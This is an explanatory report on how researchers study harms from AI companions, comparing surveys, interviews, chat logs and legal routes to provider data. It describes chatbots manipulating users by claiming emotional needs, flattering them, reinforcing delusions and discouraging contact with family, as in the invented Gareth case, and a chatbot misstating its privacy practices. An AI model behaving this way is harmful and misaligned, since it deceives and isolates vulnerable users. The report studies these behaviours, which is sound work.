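# Why research on AI companion harms relies on surveys and interviews, and what keeps researchers from the conversations

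## What is an AI companion, and what evidence could show that it harms someone?

An AI companion is a chatbot (a program that replies to people in ordinary language) that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. The idea of confiding in a chatbot dates back at least to ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords to scripted responses (Congressional Research Service, *AI Chatbots as Companions*, 2026). Today's companions run on large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict which words come next. These companions can talk about anything, recall earlier conversations and keep the same personality for months.

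Some companies build products for companionship. Replika's maker advertises it as a personal companion for people who want a friend without judgment or drama, and paying users can choose what kind of relationship they have with it. Character.AI lets people talk to customisable characters, and had more than 20 million monthly users in 2025. But many people use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for companionship. *AI Companions* (Linthicum et al., 2026), a report written after a workshop that Stanford University organised with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". Someone who opens ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet and stays to talk about a divorce is using it as a companion for that part of the conversation.

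Not all lawmakers have taken this view. The CHAT Act, a bill in the US Congress, would cover only software whose primary purpose is to simulate friendship, therapy or the like, which would seem to exclude ChatGPT. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) instead counts any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science reached a similar position in *AI Chatbots* (2026), which found no meaningful line, for policy purposes, between companion products and other chatbots that people use for company.

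Estimates of how many people use AI companions also depend on the definition. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. Ten percent said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4 percent said they used them for companionship. JCOTS adds the two and reports 14 percent, which would be right only if nobody said yes to both. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a figure of 27 percent of adult internet users. However, it includes people who used chatbots to amuse themselves, as two thirds of that group had done. Only a fifth of the group had turned to a chatbot when lonely. That is a little over 5 percent of adult internet users, which roughly agrees with Pew's 4 percent for companionship.

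### Three meanings of harm

News reports and lawsuits have linked chatbots to suicides and psychotic episodes, and researchers are trying to learn how far the chatbots are responsible. Depending on the study, "harm" may mean a harmful message, a harmful pattern over weeks, or a worse outcome in someone's life.

A harmful message is something the chatbot wrote. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, defines eight kinds of reply worth watching for. In one, the chatbot asks the user to stay, saying it has emotional needs of its own. In another, it presents itself as better than human friends. To find such replies, a researcher needs the text, a definition, and a person or classifier to apply it. A classifier is a program, often itself a language model, that labels messages automatically. Nobody needs to know anything about the user. This makes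 the work feasible at scale, and it is also why the Microsoft researchers call these behaviours risk factors rather than harm. One affectionate reply may do no damage, but if a reply helps someone plan a suicide, the text alone is reason enough to object.

Harmful patterns take time to appear. The usual examples are dependence on the chatbot, withdrawal from other people, and delusions that grow firmer as the chatbot goes along with them. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a user who mentions depressive thoughts in a single session with one whose references to them form a trend across sessions. A researcher who sees only one conversation, or questions each user only once, cannot tell these users apart. Showing a pattern requires dated messages or repeated questionnaires from the same person. Some of the evidence is also outside the chat, such as whether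 the person has stopped seeing friends.

Knox and colleagues define harm as a person's life going worse than it otherwise would have. They compare the user's actual situation with a world without the companion and with a world where the companion is more responsibly designed. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions. For example, a lonely man's well-being might be 4 out of 10 with no companion, 5 with the one he has, and 7 with a better-designed one. He is one point better off than he would be without a companion, but two points worse off than he would be with the better design, which counts as harm under Knox and colleagues' definition. A study that compares users with non-users would miss this harm, because only a comparison between designs could reveal it.

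Either way, the claim is about cause, which is much harder to prove than the existence of a bad message or a bad pattern. These claims are easy to confuse. JCOTS's table of harms, for instance, has a single entry for encouragement to violence that covers both the chatbot's support for violent thoughts and the destructive act itself. A transcript could show that the chatbot gave this support, but not whether the person would have committed the act anyway.

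Knox and colleagues include deception and reduced autonomy among their fundamental harms, alongside lower emotional well-being and death. On that view, a chatbot that convinces a contented user that it suffers whenever he logs off may already have harmed him, even if he never feels worse. His loneliness score would not show this. Whether it counts as harm is partly an ethical question, which more data will not answer.

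### Where evidence comes from

Most evidence so far is self-report, meaning what people say in a survey, interview or diary about how they use a companion or how they are doing. *RealCompanion* (2026), which tests how well language models understand people from long real conversations, also reviews psychological research on relationships with AI companions. The studies it covers used interviews, surveys, app reviews and forum posts because the conversations themselves are private.

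The conversations are stored as interaction logs, which record the messages and their times. The chatbot's provider, the company that runs it, normally holds these logs, which is why Linthicum and the co-authors want companies and universities to work together on data. Public posts show what users choose to share about their companions. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an analysis of posts made during service outages in a Reddit community for Character.AI users. Case records are documents about a person in serious trouble, such as medical notes and court filings.

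Researchers can also produce their own evidence. In a simulation, a researcher plays the part of a user, or has a language model do so, and records the chatbot's replies. This can test the chatbot under conditions that nobody would want to impose on a real person, but it can't show how the chatbot affects a person's life. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to none, and compare how the groups fare. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so later differences can be attributed to the chatbot. But Mitchell and colleagues note that participants drop out, that the people willing to take part may be unusual, and that people may chat differently when they know researchers are logging their chats.

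Unusual participants are an example of selection bias, the error that arises when the people or chats in a study differ from those outside it. Even careful national surveys are exposed to it. Of the people Pew first approached for its panel, 12 percent responded. Of those Pew then invited to join, 74 percent agreed; 40 percent of these were still active by February 2026, and 87 percent of the active members Pew sampled took the survey. Together, these rates give an overall response rate of about 3 percent. Weighting can match the sample to the population on age or education, but it doesn't correct the error that would arise if people who spend their evenings with a chatbot were less likely, or more likely, to answer surveys than others of the same age.

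Recall error is the difference between what people remember doing and what they did. Random errors would mainly make survey estimates less precise. Errors that vary with mood are worse. If unhappy users overestimate their hours and happy users underestimate them, a survey will show a link between hours and unhappiness even if none exists.

A base rate is how common something is among all users, harmed or not. Suppose researchers find 50 people who developed delusions while using a chatbot, and in 40 of the 50 logs, or 80 percent, the chatbot had told the user that he or she was uniquely gifted. If the chatbot tells 80 percent of all its users the same thing, then users who are told this are no more likely than average to develop delusions. If it tells only 5 percent of them, then flattered users are 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16 times as likely as the average user to develop delusions. That could still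 be a small risk. If one user in 10,000 develops delusions, then 16 in 10,000 flattered users do. The calculation also assumes that the 50 people resemble other harmed users, and it can't show whether the flattery or the delusions came first, since a person who already feels chosen may seek compliments.

Linked outcome data would help with that last question. These are conversation logs joined to measures of the same person's life, such as loneliness scores or health records. Without this link, a company can hold millions of conversations and not know how any of its users fared. Akpinar and colleagues give as a reason for measuring the chatbot's behaviour that the data a service collects as it runs do not include what happened to the user.

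### One user, four records

Gareth, an invented user, is 41 and dispatches lorries for a supermarket depot. He separated from his wife in December. In early January he asks a general AI assistant to improve his CV. In mid-January, after a bad night, he tells it about the separation, and by February he is talking to it most nights after midnight. He stops going to five-a-side football on Thursdays. In March he asks whether his brother, who keeps ringing, has taken his wife's side. The chatbot replies that this seems likely, and over two weeks of further questions its replies grow more certain. Gareth stops answering his brother's calls. He misses six shifts, and at the end of March he sees a doctor.

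Suppose he takes a survey that week. He ticks no when asked whether he uses a chatbot for companionship, because he thinks of it as a source of advice, but he ticks yes for emotional support. He reports using it for half an hour a day, agrees that it helps him, and scores high on a loneliness scale. That score is valuable because no other record directly measures how lonely he feels. But there is no score from December to compare it with, so nobody can tell whether he has become lonelier. The survey has no questions about the brother.

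In a ninety-minute interview, Gareth explains what the chatbot means to him. He says his friends got tired of hearing about his marriage, but the chatbot never does. A researcher could not get this explanation from a tick-box question. Gareth also says he gave up football because of his knee. He mentions the quarrel with his brother as a family matter, and the interviewer, who has not read his conversations with the chatbot, has no reason to ask what it had to do with the quarrel.

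Gareth's log has every message and its time, and shows that he used the chatbot for 85 minutes a day. In February he wrote that he could not face the lads at football, though his knee may also have kept him away. Most importantly, a researcher can read the replies about his brother in order and see how they hardened. But the log does not show whether those replies were wrong. The brother did help Gareth's wife move out, and whether a chatbot has fed a delusion or agreed with a fair suspicion depends on facts like that. The log also has a nine-day gap in February that could look like a recovery, but Gareth was using a different chatbot on his work phone.

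Gareth's health record lists a visit on 4 January for insomnia, an episode of depression seven years earlier, and the March appointment, at which the doctor signed him off work and wrote "marital breakdown". There is nothing in it about a chatbot, because the doctor did not ask and Gareth did not bring it up. If he had not seen the doctor in March, there would be no entry for that month.

With Gareth's consent, a researcher could combine the four records. The dates would then show that his insomnia came before the late-night conversations, so the chatbot did not start it, though it may have prolonged it. The combined records would fit an account in which the replies cut a vulnerable man off from his brother, but also one in which he would have had a terrible winter anyway after his marriage ended, and the chatbot kept him company. To choose between them, the researcher would need to know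 how those three months would have gone without the chatbot, or with one that had suggested ringing his brother back. A randomised experiment could estimate the average difference between these conditions across several hundred people, but nobody can observe the difference for Gareth himself.

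## Why do most studies ask users, and how accurate are the answers?

Researchers mostly learn about AI companions by asking the people who use them. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, a term that covers compulsive use of, overreliance on and emotional dependence on companion products or general assistants. Almost all of the studies used surveys. Only one used a checklist for scoring behaviour that a researcher watches directly. Most of the studies collected answers from each person only once, and 20 of the 37 studied college or university students.

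In *Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Measurement of Machine Companionship*, Banks and Li (2025) found 45 empirical studies of companionship with any kind of machine, including robots and voice assistants. Each study had between 3 and 1,381 participants. The researchers who ran these studies recruited people who were easy to reach, such as members of online panels and user communities. They measured more than 50 different variables across the studies, so two studies of "companionship" may have almost no measurements in common.

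### Why researchers ask

Researchers can approach users without a provider's permission. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) says there are few studies of companion users, relative to the number of users, because access to data from the popular apps is limited.

Asking users is also cheap. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), a Stanford study of Character.AI users, paid 1,131 people $4 each to fill in a ten-minute questionnaire, or about $4,500 in total. Interviews cost more per person but need fewer people. *Digital Companionship* (2025) paid 30 users of Replika and ChatGPT $30 each, or $900 in total, for interviews of 45 to 90 minutes, which were transcribed by software. The researchers' own time must have cost far more. The lead researcher also spent a month talking to both chatbots several times a day before the interviews began.

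Surveys also tend to get ethics approval faster. In the United States, many anonymous surveys of adults qualify for a lighter form of review, because ticking a box marked "often lonely" doesn't identify anyone. A companion log may contain the user's name, their workplace and things friends told them in confidence. Surveys with open-ended questions carry some of this risk. Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, surveyed 349 people in Belgium anonymously, but still pseudonymised the data in case respondents had identified themselves in their open-ended answers.

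Even a researcher with every chat log would have to ask users some questions, because transcripts don't measure loneliness and people seldom tell a chatbot why they opened it instead of calling a friend.

### What surveys have found

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults who had used AI for emotional support and had recent mental health problems. Just over half had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year. The researchers based the survey questions on 27 categories of reasons and experiences, which they drew from 230 Reddit posts by people in distress who mentioned AI.

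The most common reason for turning to AI, selected by 62.4 percent, was not wanting to burden or worry another person. A smaller share, 40.1 percent, said they had no one they trusted to talk to. So at least 22 percent of the sample had someone they trusted but turned to AI to avoid burdening others. Anyone reading the transcripts could easily have mistaken these people for isolated. Most respondents were also receiving treatment, with 71.3 percent in therapy, on psychiatric medication, or both.

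About a fifth (21.3 percent) feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant, who cares for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, said nobody could watch him if the participant were hospitalized. Another 27.7 percent thought their problem was not serious enough for professional help. Neither that judgment nor such practical fears appeared in the Reddit categories, so asking directly revealed motives that people had not volunteered in public.

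Surveys can also count chatbot users whom no clinic or parent knows about. For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) invited 1,727 people aged 12 to 21 from a national panel in November 2025, and 1,009 (58.4 percent) responded. After weighting, 19.2 percent had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of these, 63.3 percent had told no one. In the student sample of Bernaerts and colleagues, 35 of the 42 students who were or had been in therapy had not told their therapist about their conversations with chatbots, though half of the 42 had finished treatment, perhaps before they ever tried a chatbot. Even so, medical notes are a poor place to look for chatbot use.

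The best-known survey of teenagers is *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families. Of the 1,060 US teens aged 13 to 17 surveyed, 72 percent had used an AI companion at least once, and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. A third of the users had chosen to discuss something important or serious with a companion instead of a person, and 34 percent had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. But 80 percent of users spent more time with their friends than with companions. Most of the sample (719 teens) came from a panel that recruits randomly selected households, with an overall response rate of 10.3 percent. The other 341 came from a commercial panel whose members sign themselves up.

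Surveys can also record a person's use and well-being together, which most logs can't. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) asked 404 regular users of companion chatbots about their habits and gave them a standard loneliness questionnaire. People who reported longer sessions were very slightly lonelier. The correlation was 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for personality, social life and other factors. How often people used the chatbot had no clear relationship with loneliness.

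An average near zero could hide some people who benefit and others who suffer. Liu and colleagues sorted their respondents into seven groups, including one with heavy use and below-average loneliness (18 percent of the sample) and another with average use and high loneliness (14 percent). These groups are suggestive at best, because their score on a standard test of separation was slightly negative, which means the average respondent was about as close to a neighbouring group as to their own.

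### What interviews add

A survey can only offer the answers its designers thought of, but in an interview the user can raise something new and the researcher can ask about it. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) justifies interviewing companion users on the usual grounds that behavioural and survey data do not easily reveal what the relationship means to them or how they reason about it.

For example, *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. How users saw their companion depended partly on whether they thought it had a will of its own, and partly on how much freedom they thought the company allowed it. These beliefs matter for harm because two users may react differently when a chatbot suddenly turns formal, even though their logs could look much the same. A user who sees it as software may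 be annoyed, while one who believes the company has silenced a partner may grieve.

Such interview samples are small because researchers want to find out what kinds of experience exist, so they can stop when new interviews add nothing new. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* (2026), a study of privacy, analysed interviews in batches and stopped at 15, when further interviews mostly repeated earlier themes. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) stopped at 18.

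This rule works better for common experiences than for rare ones. If 10 percent of users have had an experience and a researcher picks 15 users at random, the chance that at least one of them has had it is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79 percent. For an experience that 1 percent of users have had, the chance is 14 percent, and for one in a thousand it is 1.5 percent. So 15 interviews will probably cover the common experiences, but researchers can learn almost nothing from them about whether a rare harm exists. This is why researchers who study delusions look for people who have already had them. And if 4 of 15 interviewees feel a certain way, researchers can't use that to estimate that 27 percent of users feel the same.

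Interviewers also depend on who volunteers and what they choose to show. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* had to screen out impostors by checking whether applicants described their use consistently. For *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, moderators of online communities reviewed the survey, and for some groups the researchers dropped questions about seeing the chatbot as human. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) combined interviews averaging 66 minutes with an optional diary, in which users reread their chat history and added screenshots. Rereading should help users remember, but they chose which passages to share, so the researchers could not tell how typical those passages were.

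### Checking the answers against the logs

Researchers seldom have both a person's answers and the chat logs needed to check them. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) obtained both for 52 people in *LLMs as Oracles*, a study of how people bring personal questions to ChatGPT and Claude, and especially how often they want the chatbot to settle the matter for them. The researchers call this using the chatbot as an oracle. They sorted personal requests into eight types, with an oracle type and a less deferential one for each of four tasks.

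| What the user is doing | Oracle request | Alternative request |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Tell me what this means | Give me several possible readings |
| Judging what is right | Tell me who is in the wrong | Set out the considerations |
| Choosing what to do | Decide for me | Map out my options |
| Expressing oneself | Write the message | Improve my draft |

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Of 932 who started the screening survey, 139 used ChatGPT or Claude regularly for personal matters and had more than 50 past conversations. Fifty-two of these completed the study. They first marked which of the eight types of request they made and ranked them by frequency. They then downloaded their chat histories and uploaded them to a tool that used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to label every message. The histories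 contained 140,834 messages, about 2,700 per person, sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent type of request. If everyone had picked one of the eight types at random, six or seven would have been right.

Participants also tended to underestimate how often they asked the chatbot what to think or do (oracle requests) and overestimate how often they asked it to help them think (the alternatives). When an oracle request was among a participant's three most frequent types, the participant ranked it in the bottom three or left it out 49 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for the alternatives. When participants ranked an alternative in their top three, it was actually in their bottom three 40 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for oracle requests. Asking the chatbot to decide was the most common type in the logs, but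 participants ranked it third. They ranked asking it to set out the considerations second, though it was second to last in the logs.

Other explanations are possible. The researchers asked participants about the past six months, while the logs covered years, but the pattern held in the 67,698 messages from those six months alone. The classifier also makes mistakes. On a test sample labelled by two trained people, it agreed with one on 72 percent of messages and with the other on 74 percent, compared with the 11 percent expected from guessing. Its errors could still change the rankings if it favoured one type whenever a message was ambiguous. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have interpreted the descriptions of the types differently from the model.

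When participants saw the results for their own messages, 92 percent agreed that the report was accurate. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them had just failed to name their own most common request. But the tool showed examples from each person's messages beside the charts, which gave them some basis for checking the results. Two thirds expressed surprise in their written comments, which suggests that many had not noticed what they were doing, rather than simply hiding it.

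The study covers types of request to general assistants, so it does not show that people misjudge their hours with a companion, or their attachment to it, to the same degree. The 52 participants were also unusually willing to upload years of private conversations, and people who would refuse might be better or worse at describing their use.

Far fewer Character.AI users named companionship as their main reason for using the app than their donated chats suggest. *RealCompanion* covers ten people's conversations over 430 participant-days, and the companion wrote first on 217 of those days. Few survey designers would think to ask who starts the conversation, and users may well not have kept count.

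The problem is older than chatbots. Earlier research found that people are poor at estimating how much they use social media, as Cheng and colleagues note in their review of the subject. This is partly because people often open these services without noticing. Someone who checks a companion app 30 times a day for a minute at a time has the same difficulty.

### Where the errors come from

Besides forgetting, another source of error is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good. Robb and Mann warn that teens may under-report behaviour they see as a problem. McBain and colleagues' finding about secrecy adds to this concern, because young people who have hidden their chatbot use from everyone may also hide it from a survey. In that study, an adult panel member in the household had to consent before a minor could take part, and some teenagers may have wondered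 who else would see their answers. If some hid their use, the 19.2 percent figure is too low. Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by asking about the benefits of AI use without suggesting possible harms.

The wording of a question can matter more than either. Robb and Mann gave teens a definition that described AI companions as "digital friends or characters" and said that ChatGPT or Claude could count if someone used them that way. The definition excluded homework help, but Robb and Mann concede that some teens may have counted it anyway. Their data suggest this happened. When asked how they used or viewed AI companions, 46 percent of all teens said as a tool or program, and 33 percent chose at least one social use, such as friendship, role-play or practising conversation. Only 12 percent chose emotional or mental health support. A headline about AI friends could therefore use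 72 percent or 33 percent, and the lower figure is closer to what most readers would take "AI friends" to mean.

Small changes in wording make trends hard to read too. McBain and colleagues reported that 13.1 percent of young people used AI for mental health advice in 2024, and 19.2 percent a year later. Use very probably grew, but the question changed slightly between the surveys, so some of the increase may come from the new wording. Surveys of different groups are also hard to compare. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret soulmates* found that 15 percent of young adults who were dating, engaged or married said they regularly used chatbots that simulate a romantic partner. An earlier Gallup survey found that 10 percent of all 18- to 28-year-olds used an AI girlfriend or boyfriend at least monthly. Because the two surveys asked different questions, the gap doesn't show that having a partner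 makes people more likely to use an AI one.

Respondents and researchers may also mean different things by the same word. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, asked 290 US chatbot users aged 18 to 25 whether they felt dependent on AI, and 74 agreed at least somewhat. Yet these people did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires for AI dependence, which are largely based on clinical work on addiction. The young adults meant constant use, saving effort and handing tasks over. The typical self-described dependent user disagreed that they used chatbots to manage their feelings, so a survey that counted this group as emotionally dependent would be wrong.

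Some harms are hard to report because they keep people from recognizing them. Varadarajan and colleagues asked whether a chatbot had ever reinforced an ungrounded belief. People can say yes only once they have come to doubt the belief, so someone in the middle of a delusion would sincerely answer no.

Even accurate answers have limits if each person gives them only once. Such a survey, called cross-sectional, measures everything at a single point in time. In Liu and colleagues' data, heavier users tended to have smaller social networks. The researchers say they cannot tell whether these users drifted away from their friends as they spent more time with the chatbot, or whether people with few friends were more inclined to use one.

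Asking the same people again would help, but few researchers have done it well. A review by Pi and Hunter found 17 studies of social AI companionship that followed people over time, according to *Only time will tell*, an account of the review by the German research centre RC Trust. Few tracked changes in use or well-being along the way. Most compared a measurement at the start with one at the end, so they would miss someone who got much worse in the third week and recovered by the eighth.

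### What the errors do to a correlation

Random errors shrink correlations. If people misjudge their use in ways unrelated to anything else, heavy and light users get mixed up, and any difference in distress between them blurs. How much depends on each measure's reliability, which is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. A perfect measure has a reliability of 1, and one that is half noise has a reliability of 0.5. For two measures x and y whose errors are random and unrelated:

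observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose the true correlation between daily use and distress is 0.30, people's estimates of their use have a reliability of 0.5, and the distress questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8. The correlation in the survey will then be, on average, 0.30 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.19.

A weaker correlation takes more people to detect. A researcher needs about 85 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, and about 215 if the correlation is 0.19. Someone who planned for 0.30 and recruited 85 people would miss a correlation of 0.19 about six times in ten, and might report that use and distress are unrelated.

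Measurement error may have shrunk the correlation of 0.10 that Liu and colleagues found between session length and loneliness. The loneliness questionnaire has a reliability of 0.84. Session length came from a single multiple-choice question, and 78 percent of respondents chose one of the two shortest options, under 15 minutes or 15 to 30 minutes. Nobody has measured that question's reliability in this sample. If it were 0.5, the true correlation would be about 0.16, and if it were 0.3, about 0.20. Both are still modest, though the second is twice the reported correlation.

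This correction is safe only if the errors are random. Distressed people might overestimate their use because they feel guilty about it or because a bad night with the chatbot is easy to remember. Suppose true daily use varies between people with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 30 minutes, and random errors have the same spread, which gives a reliability of 0.5 as before. Suppose also that, on top of these errors, people overestimate their daily use by 15 minutes for each standard deviation of extra distress.

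If true use and distress are uncorrelated, reported use will have a standard deviation of √(30² + 30² + 15²) = 45 minutes, and its correlation with actual distress will be 15 ÷ 45, or 0.33. Because the distress questionnaire is imperfect, the correlation in the survey will be 0.33 × √0.8, or about 0.30, even though the true correlation between use and distress is zero. If distressed people instead underestimate their use because they are ashamed of it, a real positive correlation can even appear negative.

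| True correlation | Errors in reported use | Correlation in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Random only | 0.19 |
| 0 | Random, and distressed people overestimate | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | Random, and distressed people overestimate | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | Random, and distressed people underestimate | −0.13 |

A bigger sample would not reduce the bias. With 10,000 respondents, the false correlation of 0.30 would only look more certain. The attenuation formula would not correct it either, because the formula always makes correlations larger and would turn 0.30 into 0.47. To detect the bias, researchers need the logs of at least some respondents, so they can check whether distressed people misjudge their use differently from everyone else.

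The same question applies to one of the more worrying results from Varadarajan and colleagues, who asked participants whether a chatbot had ever normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. Of those without active suicidal thoughts in the past year, 44.1 percent reported at least one of these, compared with 66.7 percent of those who had such thoughts and 90.5 percent of the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital. Chatbots may respond worse to people in crisis, or people in crisis may raise subjects that chatbots more often handle badly. People in crisis may also remember bad replies more vividly, or judge the same replies more harshly.

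People with and without suicidal thoughts reported almost the same benefits from using AI. This counts against the idea that the more distressed participants simply took a darker view of everything, which should have lowered their benefit scores too. But they may still have remembered bad replies more clearly, and ruling that out would require reading the conversations.

### When asking is the right method

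Self-report is still a better source than logs for some questions. Loneliness is the feeling of being isolated, whatever a person's social life looks like from outside, so the person who feels it is the best source. Questionnaires measure such feelings imperfectly, but a transcript would give clues to them at most. The same is true of motives, such as not wanting to be a burden, and of whether a teenager felt uncomfortable with what a companion said. Robb and Mann point out, though, that a teenager who felt no discomfort was not necessarily safe.

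People are less reliable when they explain what caused their feelings than when they report the feelings themselves. A user who says "The chatbot made me less lonely" is reporting a change in feeling, but also guessing how they would have felt without the chatbot, which they cannot observe. Answers about helpfulness often mix the two. In McBain and colleagues' survey, 91.7 percent of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it somewhat or very helpful. That is good evidence that they liked the advice, but McBain and colleagues point out that chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with people may explain some of the approval, and users could be pleased with advice that did nothing for them.

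Logs are most reliable for counts and durations, which users report least accurately. To find out whether Gareth's late nights with the chatbot coincided with growing loneliness, a researcher should give him the loneliness questionnaire in December and again in March, but take the hours from his log, because his own estimate was far too low.

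## Who controls the conversation records, and can the law open them?

Gareth's log is on servers that his chatbot's provider controls. A language model has no memory between replies, so each time he writes, the provider's software sends the model earlier parts of the conversation along with his new message, then saves the reply. To do this, the provider needs a copy it can read. WhatsApp's encryption keeps messages readable only on the phones of the sender and the recipient, but when someone writes to a chatbot, the recipient is the provider. A few people run companions on their own computers with downloaded models, and no company has a log of those conversations.

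Character.AI keeps every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. Each chat is linked to the user's profile and internet address, and the company has given risk scores to users it flagged, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Researchers would want to know how the company calculates those scores and whether users with high scores fare worse than others.

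Providers decide in their terms who may read users' conversations. Under the terms in force at the end of 2025, OpenAI's staff and contractors could read ChatGPT conversations to investigate abuse, help users with problems or meet legal demands. The company could also train models on the conversations unless the user opted out. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that human reviewers read conversations in which its software detects a plan to hurt other people. Anthropic asks Claude's users whether it may train on their chats and, under its 2025 policy, keeps the chats for up to five years if they agree. The policy also allows its staff to read conversations that its software flags for breaking the rules.

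Character.AI's users had more reason to be confused. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) cites a US Justice Department court filing that says the chatbot told users who asked about privacy that it would share nothing without their explicit permission. The department's lawyers found the company's privacy policy opaque and noted that it allowed some disclosure of personal information. The company also says it trains its models on users' interactions, as *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) points out.

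### Why researchers can't collect chats as they once collected posts

Much of what researchers know about social media comes from public posts. From 2021 to 2023, Twitter let approved academics download up to ten million posts a month for free. A volunteer archive called Pushshift offered Reddit posts in bulk until Reddit cut off its access in 2023. Researchers could study posts without the cooperation of the people who wrote them, and a second team could collect the same posts to check the first team's results.

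Companion chats have no public feed. Character.AI users can publish the characters they create, so an outsider can study a character's name and description, but not what people tell it. Providers sell access to their models through programming interfaces, which researchers use a great deal. These interfaces only let researchers send new messages and receive replies, not read other people's past conversations.

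At the end of 2025, OpenAI's terms also barred users from extracting data or output automatically, and Anthropic's barred them from crawling, scraping or harvesting data from its services. Even without these rules, a scraping program could reach only the conversations in the account it had logged in to, so the rules matter more to someone who wants to help users copy their own histories. Users can usually request a copy from the provider instead, and data donation relies on these copies.

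### Why providers keep the records closed

Providers' first reason for withholding conversations is user trust. People tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, and some would stop if they thought university researchers were reading. Companies also remember that an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, used a personality quiz to collect data on up to 87 million Facebook users and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, later fined Facebook $5 billion over its privacy practices. A provider's lawyer could reasonably conclude that the company would be blamed for a researcher's misconduct.

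Liability is another reason for companies to withhold conversation records, though they are less likely to say so publicly. Families of at least seven users who died by suicide or suffered mental health harms have sued Character.AI, according to Smalley. If outside researchers found that a certain kind of reply tended to come before a crisis, a lawyer for the next family to sue would cite the finding. The records can also expose trade secrets, such as how a safety filter works and what keeps users coming back, and a competitor could train its own model on the replies.

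Researchers complain that, for these reasons, only the company can judge its own product. JCOTS, the Virginia commission, describes this as an "information asymmetry" in which companies guard their data and test reports, so governments and independent researchers must gather their own evidence slowly and often indirectly. It found no independent, verifiable safety testing or incident reporting for commercial chatbots. It also looked to social media for lessons and concluded that a lack of public data had delayed action there and that companies' voluntary commitments had mostly failed to reduce harm.

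Privacy is a strong argument against publishing the conversations, because removing names may not be enough to protect people. It is a weaker argument against letting a few approved people study the records under supervision, since providers already let staff and contractors read some of them. The trade secrets argument has a similar weakness, since Character.AI appears to have shared sensitive information with outsiders when it had something to gain. According to the attorneys general, when the company went up for sale, it gave bidders information about its safety failures and possible legal trouble that it had not given to the court, the states or its users.

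### What the law can compel

Four kinds of legal power could reach some of what providers hold.

| Route | What it compels | Who sees the result | Does it reach conversations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines give data to approved researchers | The researchers, who must publish their findings | Perhaps, but few companion services qualify |
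| The FTC's 2025 orders | Seven companies answer questions about companion chatbots | FTC staff, and the public if the FTC reports | Mostly not |
| California's SB 243 | Companion providers report crisis referrals each year | A state office, then the public | No |
| Court-ordered disclosure | A party hands over records relevant to a case | Usually the other side's lawyers and experts | Yes |

#### Researcher access in Europe

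Only Article 40 was written for researchers. To use it, a researcher applies to the regulator in the EU country where the provider is based, which for many American companies is Ireland. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and is asking for no more than the project needs. It then sends the provider a formal request. The provider can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if disclosure would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but the regulator decides. Researchers have been able to use this procedure since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

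The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which under the Act include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, so a study of emotional dependence could easily qualify. The data need not be public, so in principle the request could include conversations, although European privacy law would limit how much of any one person's conversations a researcher could see. Another part of Article 40 gives researchers quicker access, but only to publicly accessible data, which excludes private chats.

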